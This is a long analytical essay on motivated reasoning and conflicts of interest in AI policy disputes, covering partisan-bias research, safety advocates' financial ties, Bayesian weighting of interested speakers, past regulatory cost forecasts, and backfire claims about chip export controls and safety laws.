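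Political opponents tend to think bias is mainly the other side's problem. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu and colleagues, 2018) tested this by combining 51 experiments involving 18,815 Americans. In each experiment, people judged information that was identical except for which side it favoured. In one, Democrats and Republicans liked the same welfare policy better when they thought their own party supported it. The average correlation between people's ratings and whether the information suited their politics was 0.245, so politics accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in ratings (0.245² ≈ 0.06). The correlation was 0.235 for liberals and 0.255 for conservatives, a difference that could easily be chance. The effect was only about half as large in unpublished experiments as in published ones, so the true average may be lower.

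The psychologists Baron and Jost disputed this conclusion in *False Equivalence*. They argued that the experimenters had picked topics on which the two sides were likely to look equally biased. They also argued that it can be rational to distrust a study that contradicts what you already believe, just as it is rational to distrust your bathroom scales if they show that you lost 20 kilograms overnight.

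In their reply, *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents*, Ditto, Clark and colleagues pointed out that they had included only experiments in which people judged the information itself, for example by rating the quality of a study. Someone with strong prior beliefs has good reason to keep them after one surprising result, but little reason to call the study's sample too small if they would have accepted the same sample with a different result.

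Bias is still hard to separate from honest disagreement about what to trust. *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*, a review of research on climate opinion, concludes that the evidence fits motivated reasoning no better than it fits people wanting to be accurate but finding different sources credible. *Of preferences and priors* reports a stricter test, in experiments with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated a study's quality before learning its result, and others afterwards. Among those who knew the result, existing beliefs and what they wanted to be true independently biased their ratings.

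These experiments tested how people judge subjects such as gun control and the death penalty, not how AI safety advocates judge criticism of their own work. Rationalists have spent years practising reasoning, which may make them fairer or only better at finding flaws in what they dislike. The effect also ranged from almost nothing to about twice the average across experiments, so we can't infer from the average how biased any particular group is.

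Researchers could run a simple, direct test by asking a group of safety advocates to rate a method for estimating how much ChatGPT sped up AI. Half would rate the method before learning whether its estimate was one week or three years, and the other half would rate it afterward.

### Shares, jobs and friends

Anthropic gives its employees shares after six months, and those shares have traded publicly since November 2026. An employee who came to believe that Anthropic had made the AI race more dangerous would have to think about leaving, and perhaps about supporting laws that would reduce the value of those shares.

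Some people who have funded safety work have a similar interest. Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main source of Open Philanthropy's money, invested in Anthropic's first funding round. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, invested later. Even a donor who plans to give everything away has a reason to want the shares to rise, because the proceeds would pay for more good causes. So do charities hoping to receive some of the wealth Anthropic's co-founders have promised to donate.

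In a public online exchange, a critic suggested to Tallinn that Anthropic would have had a harder time starting up without his money, and asked whether the safety work he supported had made up for any harm. Tallinn agreed that this was a real question, but answered that prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money and that venture capital firms would probably have funded Anthropic instead, as they had funded other companies started by people from OpenAI. He may be right, but an investor would also want to believe this. Records of who else offered Anthropic money in 2021 would help to check it.

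Some ties are personal. Karnofsky lived with OpenAI researchers when Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI. The foundation rightly disclosed these ties, but disclosure doesn't make it easier to conclude that a housemate's work is dangerous.

People also worry about their careers. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, wrote that an employee of a leading AI company had told him he would sign a 2025 statement against superintelligence if he weren't afraid of the professional consequences. This is one second-hand account. Contracts can also keep people quiet, and OpenAI's might have silenced Kokotajlo if he had signed it. A critical post on an effective altruism forum reports that Anthropic put similar clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI's caused an outcry. So former employees' silence is weak evidence that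 they think the critics are wrong.

Safety advocates may also dismiss backfire criticism because it is hard to admit a mistake. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng writes that people who issue mild warnings about AI get attention for them, become more alarmist, and then feel obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. Ng was trying to explain why people exaggerate the dangers, but the same pressure would make it hard for them to reconsider their own record. For someone who took a lower salary for ten years to make AI safer, agreeing with the criticism would mean accepting that the work had made AI more dangerous.

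These pressures don't affect all safety advocates in the same way. An Anthropic employee has the most to lose from the charge that safety-minded companies accelerated the AI race. A campaigner at PauseAI, which wants AI development to stop, might readily accept that charge but hate to learn that warnings of extinction had drawn money into AI. Someone who spent a year lobbying for a state law would not want to hear that it helped Google. Asking which criticism a particular person would find hard to accept is therefore more useful than asking whether safety advocates in general are biased.

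### Two exposés

Critics and defenders of the safety community have each tried to discredit the other side by tracing its money and connections. In her Techdirt article *2024*, communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt argues that concern about AI catastrophe is a top-down movement, not a grassroots one. She says a few billionaires linked to effective altruism, mainly Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried, have provided much of its funding. She puts the total from effective altruism at $1.6 billion and says this money has helped the field grow to hundreds of organisations.

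Her notes account for most of that total. About $780 million is Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk and related categories, though the names of some of those categories also cover other global catastrophes. Another $674 million is what the Future of Life Institute had after it sold a huge donation of cryptocurrency, not what it spent on advocacy, and Weiss-Blatt doesn't trace the donation to any of the three men. Still, she is right that a small number of donors have paid for a large part of the field. Without them, fewer people would probably be working full-time to warn the public about AI.

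In September 2026, Johnston, who runs a non-profit called The Midas Project, investigated a wave of attacks on safety advocates set off by Coxon's resignation. Using AI tools and keyword searches, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and identified dozens of accounts spreading the attacks. He sorted their posts into nine themes, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult" or linking AI safety to the "woke left". Every theme spiked immediately after the resignation. The accounts promoting these themes included Andreessen Horowitz, the political fund Leading the Future and the White House. But Johnston also found active accounts with no known ties to the industry, and a few left-wing critics who thought the fears were industry hype.

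That is good evidence that people with money at stake helped spread the backlash, but weaker evidence that they coordinated it. Dozens of people could have reacted independently to a thread with 173 million views, and their tweets would still have spiked at the same time. Payments or shared drafts would be better evidence of coordination. And because Johnston looked for accounts promoting the backlash, his sample can't show what share of all criticism came from people connected to the industry.

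Neither exposé can be used to establish whether advanced AI is likely to cause a catastrophe or whether regulation would help. If donors' money were enough to discredit the warnings, industry money would be enough to discredit the replies, and almost no one in the debate would be credible. Many of the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys share the worry but don't work for the groups Weiss-Blatt describes, and many people who oppose AI regulation have no financial stake in the industry.

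Readers can also use the two articles to check whether they are being even-handed. Someone who immediately saw the problems with the $1.6 billion figure but didn't wonder how Johnston had chosen his tweets was probably being harder on the article whose conclusion they disliked.

### Evidence against general bad faith

Safety advocates sometimes criticise their own side publicly. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, says that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". It accuses the company of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised the statement. The Center announced in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*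 (2026) that it had signed. *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026) reported that about 430 people had signed by the following evening.

According to Constantin, the centre also complained that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage. It said that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken safety bills and, in February, had weakened its own safety policy by dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally. Anthropic defends dropping them by arguing that a company that paused alone would fall behind its rivals without making the world much safer.

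The signatories included Tegmark, the leaders of PauseAI, and the president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded. Several critics of the safety community also signed, including Pinker, Marcus and Torres. So did Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Johnston signed too, although the accusations he had catalogued in September included the claim that people who warn about AI are helping to entrench Anthropic. He can consistently believe that Anthropic lobbies for itself and that most people who warn about AI aren't working for Anthropic.

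Another signatory, Holly Elmore of PauseAI US, had already accused Anthropic of "safety washing". Elmore writes in *Anthropic delenda est* that people ask her why she attacks Anthropic when other AI companies are worse. The question suggests that at least some of them still see Anthropic as the good company.

The statement is strong evidence against the idea that safety groups are fronts for Anthropic, but much weaker evidence that they can criticise themselves. PauseAI loses little by condemning a company it already wanted to stop, and signing didn't require anyone to consider whether their own campaigning had done harm. No signatory listed on the statement's website gives a current job at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. We would expect this if shares and careers influence employees of those companies, but also if those employees disagree with the statement.

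Other cases offer better evidence of self-criticism. Habryka and Pace closed an office they had worked to build, partly because they suspected it was doing harm. The 2025 post that blames Anthropic's founders for speeding up AI appeared on a forum for effective altruists, where many readers admire those founders. People who only wanted to protect a movement would be unlikely to do either.

### Telling a reasoned rejection from a motivated one

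Edwards and Smith's experiments suggest that people examine unwelcome arguments at greater length, so a long, detailed rebuttal may not be a sign of fair reasoning. A motivated critic may write ten pages on the flaws of one study and none on the flaws of another. Whether the critic applies the same standard to both studies is a better test of fairness.

For example, Zhang and colleagues studied only 30 firms affected by export controls and found that being put on the Entity List increased patenting. A supporter of the controls can reasonably object that the sample is small, but the objection is convincing only if the supporter would also have made it had patenting fallen. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed imagining the opposite result in this way as a remedy for bias, because they thought people often overlook possibilities that conflict with their beliefs.

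AI Impacts did reasonably well by this standard. It criticised O'Donovan's survey for a low response rate, though its own rate wasn't high either. But it had tested its results for signs that frightened researchers were more likely to reply, and finding such signs could have undermined those results.

Safety advocates may also dismiss backfire criticism by answering an easier claim than the one critics made. For example, Alexander's essay has good evidence that AI companies didn't invent the danger to sell products, but citing it wouldn't refute the claim that warnings speed up AI.

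A concession is a good sign if it weakens the speaker's own case, which a remark like "of course nobody is perfect" does not do. Christiano, for example, was defending his own work on human feedback when he admitted that one of his objections to Habryka's estimate was mistaken, and the correction made ChatGPT's effect on investment look more plausible.

One safety advocate, annoyed by the accusation that the community keeps raising false alarms, asked people on Twitter for specific predictions of AI disaster that had already proved false. None of the replies met the advocate's standard. But the advocate conceded that one think tank had mistakenly set its computing threshold for models that might threaten human existence so low that companies had already released models above it. Weiss-Blatt makes a similar complaint about the Center for AI Safety, which she says proposed a limit that would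 have banned Meta's Llama 2. The advocate made an honest attempt to find failed predictions, but admitted to having set a high bar and asked mostly people with similar views, so the search doesn't prove that there were none.

All these signs are about how someone reasons, and a person can reason badly and still be right. Ng prefers to argue about a policy's effects rather than its supporters' motives, partly because motives are hard to guess. That works well when there is good evidence about the effects. It is harder with the acceleration charge, where estimates range from days to years and many of the people who know most about what happened took part in it.

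## How much a speaker's interest should count against a claim

Few people can check for themselves whether export controls have strengthened Chinese chipmaking, so most have to decide how much to trust the people who say they have. An interested speaker is one who gains money, power or standing if others accept a claim. How much to trust such a speaker depends on how likely they would be to make the same claim if it were false.

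### The arithmetic

In *Argument Content and Argument Source* (2009), Hahn, Harris and Corner work out how much a speaker's interest should count against a claim using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule uses three numbers: how probable the claim seemed beforehand, how likely the speaker was to make the statement if the claim is true, and how likely the speaker was to make it if the claim is false. The second number divided by the third is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the statement is no evidence for or against the claim.

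Suppose a reader thinks there is a 40 percent chance that chip controls have backfired and a 60 percent chance that they have worked, ignoring anything in between. A chip seller then announces that they have backfired. The seller wants its customers back either way, so there is a 95 percent chance it would say this if the controls had backfired and a 90 percent chance if they had worked.

- Backfired, and the seller says so: 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.38
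- Worked, and the seller says they backfired: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54
- Chance that they backfired, given the announcement: 0.38 ÷ (0.38 + 0.54) ≈ 41 percent

The announcement has moved the reader's estimate by about one percentage point. Suppose the same seller admits that the controls work. The seller would make this admission with probability 0.10 if they work and 0.01 if they don't.

- Worked, and the seller admits it: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06
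- Backfired, and the seller says they worked: 0.40 × 0.01 = 0.004
- Chance that they worked, given the admission: 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.004) ≈ 94 percent

The admission is unlikely whether or not it is true, but it is ten times as likely if it is true. These numbers are illustrative, and a reader who trusted the seller more would choose others. If the seller would announce a backfire only half the time when there hadn't been one, the announcement would raise the reader's estimate of the probability of a backfire from 40 to 56 percent.

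Repetition adds less than it seems to. If ten sellers each decided independently what to say, their announcements would together raise 40 percent to about 53. But companies with the same interest and the same trade association don't decide independently, and neither do ten charities with the same donor.

The same calculation applies to safety advocates. A group that exists to stop AI development would probably call a new model dangerous whether or not it was, so the group's warning is weak evidence of danger. If the group had feared a model and then announced that it was safe, that would be much stronger evidence.

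### Admissions that aren't what they seem

An admission is strong evidence only if it really goes against the speaker's interest. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, mention the chemical company du Pont, whose response to limits on CFCs, gases that damage the ozone layer, seemed enlightened. Du Pont owned patents on several promising substitutes and may have expected to gain market share. David Sacks suspects Anthropic of a similar motive in asking for AI regulation.

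An admission can be much weaker evidence when the speaker has a hidden motive for making it. If the chip seller had another reason to praise the controls, and would praise them with probability 0.05 even if they had backfired, its admission would raise the reader's estimate from 60 percent to 75 percent instead of 94 percent.

The speaker also has to be in a position to know. A chip seller knows how many sales it has lost in China, but it may have little idea how many chips Huawei would have made without the controls. Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan yet is convincing partly because he leads alignment science there. An equally candid concession from him about Chinese factories would have been much less informative, because that is outside his work.

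### What comes with the assertion

The one-point change in the example applies only to the seller's bare assertion. If the chip seller also publishes sales figures, or an argument about what limits Huawei's output, readers have to judge these on their own merits. Rejecting them because of the seller's motive would be the genetic fallacy. It would also waste information because, as Harrington and colleagues point out, regulated companies generally know more than regulators or campaigners about how to comply with a rule.

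Evidence that nobody else can inspect, by contrast, is only as good as the speaker's word. Suppose a lobbyist describes an unpublished study that would prove his claim if the description were accurate. Suppose also that there is a 60 percent chance he is reporting honestly and a 40 percent chance he would have given the same description whatever the study found. A reader who initially thought the claim 50 percent likely should go no higher than 71 percent (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4)), however impressive the study sounds. Hahn and colleagues show that a limit like this applies to any partly reliable source. Publishing the data removes the limit, because readers no longer need to rely on the lobbyist.

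People seem to combine a source's reliability with the strength of its evidence roughly as the theory recommends. Hahn and colleagues gave 97 sixth-form students short dialogues on topics such as whether a drug was safe. The speaker said it was because either one experiment or fifty had found no side effects, and had read this either in the journal *Science* or in a circular email. The students found fifty experiments more convincing than one, and the extra experiments made more difference when the source was *Science*. But the study varied the source's reliability, not what it stood to gain, and readers may find a circular email easier to discount than a confident chief executive.

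### When it is fair to bring up bias

Textbooks usually treat an attack on the speaker, or *ad hominem*, as a fallacy. According to Scientific American, the philosopher Douglas Walton held that such attacks are usually fallacious but can be legitimate when they bear on the point at issue.

Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, examine attacks claiming that an opponent's circumstances leave them in no position to take a certain view. For example, someone might say that a chip seller has no business commenting on export controls. The seller's interest is a good reason not to take its word, but it doesn't justify keeping the seller out of the discussion.

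Walton also proposed questions to ask about an expert's opinion, several of which appear in *Trust based on bias*. They include whether the expert is personally reliable, whether other experts agree, and whether the opinion rests on evidence. Suppose an Anthropic researcher who owns shares in the company says that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The shares bear only on the researcher's reliability. Readers can still ask biologists who own no shares and look at the test results, and if both support the claim, the shares hardly matter.

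A speaker can have an interest in a claim without being biased. Walton understood bias as a failure of critical doubt, which shows when someone refuses to consider contrary evidence. A critic who accuses a speaker of bias should therefore be able to point to evidence the speaker ignored, as well as to an interest such as a salary.

Appeals to bias go wrong most clearly when they discredit in advance anything the speaker could say, which philosophers call poisoning the well. Suppose a critic says Nvidia opposes export controls out of greed, but would dismiss its support for them as public relations. The critic may be right to ignore both. But if Nvidia is bound to say one or the other, they can't both be evidence that the controls work, because if one makes that more likely, the other makes it less likely.

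*Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* goes further than Walton and denies that personal attacks are a distinct kind of fallacy. In practice, both positions require the critic to explain why the attack is relevant, but this requirement may not be enough to protect the audience. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious bias can make an irrelevant attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant.

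### True facts chosen to mislead

A speaker can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose an AI developer runs safety tests that a safe model passes 90 percent of the time and a dangerous one 50 percent of the time. If it runs three tests and the model passes them all, the likelihood ratio is (0.9 ÷ 0.5)³, or about 5.8. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the model was safe should now be about 85 percent confident.

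But suppose the developer ran 20 tests and published three that the model passed. Even a dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least three out of 20, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the reader should stay at 50 percent. The published results are true and the same in both cases, so checking them wouldn't reveal the problem. The reader could find it by asking how many tests the developer ran.

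Sometimes an omission is informative. Hahn has studied how people can be "damned by faint praise". If a referee writes only that a job applicant is punctual, employers think less of the applicant, because they assume the referee would have mentioned something better. Likewise, a developer that usually publishes 20 results and this time publishes three gives readers a reason to worry. Readers can draw this inference only if they know what to expect, and few people know which tests an AI company runs.

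Both sides in disputes over the cost of regulation choose examples that suit them. Harrington and colleagues noticed that people who think governments underestimate costs tend to cite whole programmes, above all Superfund, which began as a plan to clean up a few polluted sites and grew enormously. People who think governments overestimate costs prefer to cite single rules, especially the American limits on sulphur dioxide. Early industry estimates put the cost of cutting emissions as high as $1,500 a ton, but by 1999 a permit to emit a ton was selling for about $150. Both examples are accurate, but neither shows whether governments usually underestimate or overestimate costs.

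The list of companies that Andreessen Horowitz said had left California or expanded elsewhere has the same weakness. To judge whether the state was losing businesses, a reader would also need to know how many had arrived.

### How forecasts about regulation turned out

Checking old forecasts is one way to find out how far to discount those from interested speakers. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (2000) compared regulators' cost estimates for 28 rules with later estimates of the actual costs. Most were American rules on pollution or workplace safety. The regulators' estimates of total cost were too high for 14 rules and too low for three. An estimate generally counted as accurate if it was within 25 percent of the later figure.

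Those overestimates are only partly evidence that rules are cheaper than they look, because some rules did less than regulators expected. Suppose an agency expects 100 factories to spend $200,000 each, for a total of $20 million, but only 60 comply and the total is $12 million. The agency has overestimated the total by two-thirds even though it was right about the cost per factory, and the public gets only 60 percent of the expected clean-up. The two American agencies that wrote most of the rules underestimated the cost per unit about as often as they overestimated it.

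New technology and simple adaptation explain some of the other overestimates. When American officials set a limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene in cattle, they had an estimate that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and destroyed three.

These results also count against a popular argument from motive. Some critics had expected regulators to understate costs because agencies gain power by regulating. Harrington and colleagues found no sign that the two main American agencies did so systematically. One of them, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), had paid for part of the research, and Morgenstern was on leave from a post there. But the research also found that the EPA's rules often achieved less than the agency had promised, which the EPA would hardly have wanted.

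They left out industry's own forecasts because companies might exaggerate for strategic reasons. Other researchers have checked some of those forecasts. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson, 2011) summarises ten surveys, including the four in the table.

| Survey | Whose forecasts | Rules | Forecasts that were too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | Industry | 5 | 4 |
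| Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett, 1980 | EPA | 5 | 3 |
| Hodges, 1997 | Industry | 12 | 12 |
| Harrington and colleagues, 2000 | Regulators | 28 | 14 |
| Office of Management and Budget, 2005 | Regulators | 40 | 16 |

In 11 of Hodges's 12 cases, the forecast was more than double the later cost. One case concerned vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. According to The American Prospect, the head of Firestone's plastics division said that a strict limit on workers' exposure would lead his industry to "economic disaster". The limit took effect, compliance cost about $20 million a year, and the price of the plastic rose by about 6 percent. But Harrington and colleagues objected that Hodges sometimes compared an early forecast with a later forecast instead of with the actual cost.

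One example is REACH, the European Union's law on registering chemicals. ChemSec, which campaigns for stricter chemical rules, reports in *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* (2019) that the industry's trade association expected total costs of €20 billion to €30 billion, while the European Commission expected direct costs of €2.3 billion. Registration cost €3 billion. The three figures don't cover the same costs. Registration was the largest expense but not the only one, so the industry's forecast was probably less wrong than it looks, and the Commission's was too low.

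Companies can overestimate the cost of complying with a law without being dishonest. *Ex-post costs to business of EU environmental legislation* found little evidence that companies knowingly gave biased estimates, and attributed the largest errors to technologies that appeared after the law. Some forecasts may also have been nearly right when companies made them. If an industry's protests delay a rule by several years, engineers have time to find a cheaper way to comply, and the original forecast then looks much too high.

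Simpson, an economist at the EPA, also warns that counting overestimates can't prove bias. Suppose rules of a certain kind cost $50 million nine times out of ten and $550 million the tenth time. The average is $100 million, so a regulator who always forecasts $100 million is right on average but too high nine times out of ten. Simpson tested 18 regulators' estimates in a way that avoids this problem and couldn't rule out that they were unbiased. The estimates were still very inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times that cost.

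Later reviews have made the pattern of overestimation look weaker. The Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American regulators, found 16 overestimates but also 12 underestimates. *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation* (Morgenstern, 2018) found a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined 28 studies of 13 EPA rules and called the earlier evidence of overestimation "largely suggestive". For nearly 70 percent of the rules, companies had complied in ways substantially different from those the EPA expected.

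It is therefore reasonable to discount an industry's forecast of ruin more heavily than a regulator's estimate, but there is no standard discount to apply. The record also covers only rules that took effect, not vetoed bills like SB 1047. It concerns cost rather than backfires, and an AI safety law could cost developers a tenth of what they predicted and still make AI more dangerous.

### How campaigners' predictions turned out

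Researchers have done less to check the predictions of advocacy groups. The closest work is on false alarms, meaning rules against dangers that turned out to be minor or imaginary. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) collects 88 cases that people had described as false alarms and concludes that only four were.

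The 95 percent figure measures the accuracy of the accusations, not of warnings in general, because the researchers started from accusations rather than from a list of all warnings. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, disputed even that, objecting that they had counted many highly uncertain risks as real. If nobody has shown a chemical to be either harmful or safe, a warning about it can't be counted as a confirmed danger or a confirmed false alarm.

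Energy forecasts are easier to check. Motherboard's *Guess Who Accurately Predicted the Explosion of the Clean Energy Market* describes an analysis in which a 2010 scenario from Greenpeace came closest to the actual growth of renewable power. Greenpeace wanted that growth, yet its scenario was much too low for solar power. ExxonMobil's forecast erred in the direction that suited its business. In 2005 the company projected that wind and solar would supply 1 percent of the world's energy by 2030. Wind and solar reached that share in 2012, according to Oil Change International's *Don't Believe the Oil Companies' Phoney Forecasts*. Oil Change International is a campaign group and had good reason to pick the company's worst forecasts.

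Safety advocates have made at least one detailed forecast that can be checked, the scenario *AI 2027*. Early in 2026 its publisher, the AI Futures Project, compared the predictions for 2025 with what had happened. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reported that AI had progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace on the measures the group could quantify. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75 percent, but the group thought that was a worse indicator and used the less flattering figure.

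Progress in the scenario's first year was therefore too fast, an error in the direction one would expect from people who want the public to take AI more seriously. The scenario was still much closer to what happened than a forecast of no progress would have been. FutureSearch, a forecasting company that had studied the scenario beforehand and expected slower progress, wrote a year later that many of the scenario's specific predictions seemed "scarily close" to reality.

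## What the cases have in common and the norms of argument they call for

Forecasters could grade *AI 2027* because the scenario gave dates and numbers. Most backfire claims about AI give neither, so people can argue about them for years without finding out who was right. The table compares the five claims.

| Claim | Stated goal of the measure | Proposed mechanism | Counterfactual | Best evidence for the claim | Who gains if people believe it | Still unmeasured |
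|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings of catastrophe speed up AI | Get people to take the danger seriously | Warnings make AI look powerful and attract money and governments | The same products and revenue, without the warnings | Mostly argument and anecdote | Companies that dislike the warnings, and critics who want attention for present harms | How much investment the warnings caused, and how much restraint |
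| AI rules entrench the largest companies | Prevent accidents and, for some supporters, limit big companies' power | Fixed costs and queues keep small rivals out | The same market without the rule | Concentration among web vendors after Europe's data protection law | Start-up investors and companies that want light rules | Entry and market shares after an AI rule |
| Chip controls speed up Chinese chipmaking | Limit China's computing power and its ability to make chips | Chinese firms lose foreign suppliers and develop substitutes | Continued sales of American chips and equipment | More research and patenting after the 2007 controls | Nvidia and the Chinese government | How much computing power China would have had |
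| Safety laws hand the lead to China | Prevent an AI catastrophe | Delay and cost push developers out or hold them back | The same developers without the law | Reasoning about many conflicting laws, more than any observed departures | AI companies and their investors | Days of delay per model, and how careful the rivals are |
| The safety community accelerated the race | Make advanced AI safe | Its members inspired, funded and staffed AI companies | A history of AI without the community | OpenAI's early emails, and rivals' reluctance to build a GPT-3 | Opponents of regulation, and campaigners who want AI companies to stop | Months of acceleration, and how much safety they bought |

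All five mechanisms are plausible, and critics are probably right about at least some of the side effects. But nobody has worked out the net effect in any of the cases. In all five disputes, people on both sides also have a stake in the outcome.

### How far each claim can be tested

Export controls are the easiest to study because they took effect on known dates and applied to some firms and products but not others. Officials dropped 18 product categories from the 2007 rule, which gave Liu and colleagues a comparison group. The main limitation is that the available records cover patents, sales and research spending better than they cover computing power, which matters more.

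The acceleration charge is the hardest to test because nobody can rerun the history of AI without Yudkowsky's conference or Open Philanthropy's grant. Historians can check individual causal links, such as whether anyone else would have funded DeepMind in 2010. Even a full set of answers wouldn't establish the length of any acceleration in months, though it might narrow the range of estimates. A narrower range would help someone deciding whether to fund another cautious AI company.

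The other three claims fall in between. States and countries pass AI laws at different times, and many laws exempt small developers, so economists will be able to compare similar companies with and without a given duty. But so few companies train frontier models that the samples will be tiny. An experiment would show how investors respond to one warning of catastrophe, but not how years of warnings affected the industry.

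### Five recurring faults

Some backfire arguments treat a side effect as net harm. Engineers who can't buy enough chips learn to do more with the ones they have. Abiri cites a January 2025 Brookings article which argued on these grounds that export controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress. Suppose the shortage makes engineers 50 percent more efficient but leaves them with half as many chips. They can then do 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 times as much work as before, so the efficiency gain only partly offsets the loss of chips. With half as many chips, the controls would backfire on this measure only if they more than doubled efficiency. Anyone who says a policy backfires should therefore name the mechanism and an alternative policy, and compare the total results of the two policies.

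**Changing the outcome.** In Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*, Huang says that Huawei had a record year and that Chinese companies are "flourishing in our absence". The controls were meant to keep China from gaining computing power and the ability to make advanced chips, not to keep Huawei from having a record year. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are so much weaker that they provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's.

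Other studies of the controls measure effects on American companies. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models the revenue, research spending and jobs American chip firms would lose if they could sell less to China. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no effect on innovation and called the wider debate "largely anecdotal". Both questions matter, but answering them doesn't show whether China has more chips because of the controls. Speakers should name the outcome they are arguing about before they present evidence, stick to it, and make a separate claim about any other outcome they care about.

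Some backfire arguments leave out how large the effect is and when it should appear. Altman's tweet that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to accelerate AGI would be true whether Yudkowsky had brought it forward by a week or by ten years, as long as no one else had brought it forward by as much. The difference matters a great deal in judging whether his warnings were worthwhile. A speaker who can't give an exact figure can still give a range, such as one to six months, and say when the effect should be visible.

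**Answering a causal claim with a motive.** Huang met Republican senators in December 2025 to discuss AI policy. Brown's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* quotes a critic who said Huang was not the person to ask for "objective advice" about selling technology to China. This criticism doesn't address whether keeping Nvidia out of China would help Huawei. Speakers should disclose their interests at the outset so that nobody has to spend the discussion exposing them. Critics who bring up a speaker's motive should also answer the argument.

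The same standard of proof should apply to a measure's benefits and its harms, but both sides in AI policy disputes sometimes accept backfire arguments only when those arguments hurt their opponents. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom about SB 1047. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes a sentence from the letter in which they criticise the bill's emphasis on "hypothetical risks" and then warn of unintended consequences for American competitiveness, which were also hypothetical. Safety advocates make the reverse mistake when they treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe as reason enough for a law but demand proof that the law would slow anyone down.

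One way to check whether people apply a single standard is to ask what evidence would change their minds. Global Times' *Hawkish US lawmakers have gotten worked up, let them fuss* (2026), an editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, said that Washington's quarrel over Huang would not affect the accelerating pace of China's technological advance. A day later, Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) quoted experts who warned that tighter controls risked speeding up China's development of alternatives. The editorial makes a futility argument and the experts make a backfire argument, so a newspaper that prints both can say it was right whether Chinese chipmaking speeds up or continues at the same pace.

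### A slogan rewritten

AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) quotes what Huang told investors in 2025: "Shielding Chinese chipmakers from US competition only strengthens them abroad and weakens America's position." The sentence contains at least two claims, and neither has a size or a date. The first could become:

> If the United States bans all sales of Nvidia's AI chips to China from January 2027, Huawei will produce at least 50 percent more AI computing power in 2029 than if Nvidia could sell its H200 chip there under licence. Huawei will use the revenue from its extra sales to pay for more production. American limits on memory and chipmaking equipment are the same in both cases.

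The 50 percent is only an example, and Huang would have to supply his own figure. But the rewritten claim is specific enough to investigate. For instance, Epoch AI thinks a shortage of high-bandwidth memory is the main limit on Huawei's production, so researchers could ask whether the extra sales would pay for more memory.

Even if this claim is true, a ban would not necessarily weaken America's position. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022. A 50 percent increase would add the equivalent of 440,000. The H200 has about the same raw processing power as the H100, so China would gain computing power from the ban only if it would otherwise have bought fewer than about 440,000 H200s a year. That is about 2 percent of Nvidia's estimated output, which is equivalent to 23 million H100s. How many H200s China would buy depends partly on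 whether Beijing keeps restricting purchases, as it did in 2026.

The claim also needs an agreed way to count Huawei's chips. The Council on Foreign Relations treated 800,000 chips in 2025 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimates. Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei made that many. A prediction about 2029 should therefore specify whose count will be used to judge it.

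Amodei's argument also needs to be more specific. In January 2026 he wrote that selling China chips would not get it "addicted" to American technology, because China would build its own industry "one way or another", and that the sales would meanwhile give it "a big boost". He implies that the sales have little effect on how fast China's chipmakers grow, but he doesn't say how little, or how big the boost would be. He could say, for example, that allowing the sales would change Huawei's output in 2029 by less than 10 percent. He and Huang would then disagree about a quantity that others could try to estimate.

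### Objections to the norms

Legislators often have to decide before anyone can estimate these effects well. If they wait for proof that a rule would help, they could end up acting only after a disaster. Casper and colleagues use the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before the launch that destroyed it, to show that a good record can hide a serious danger.

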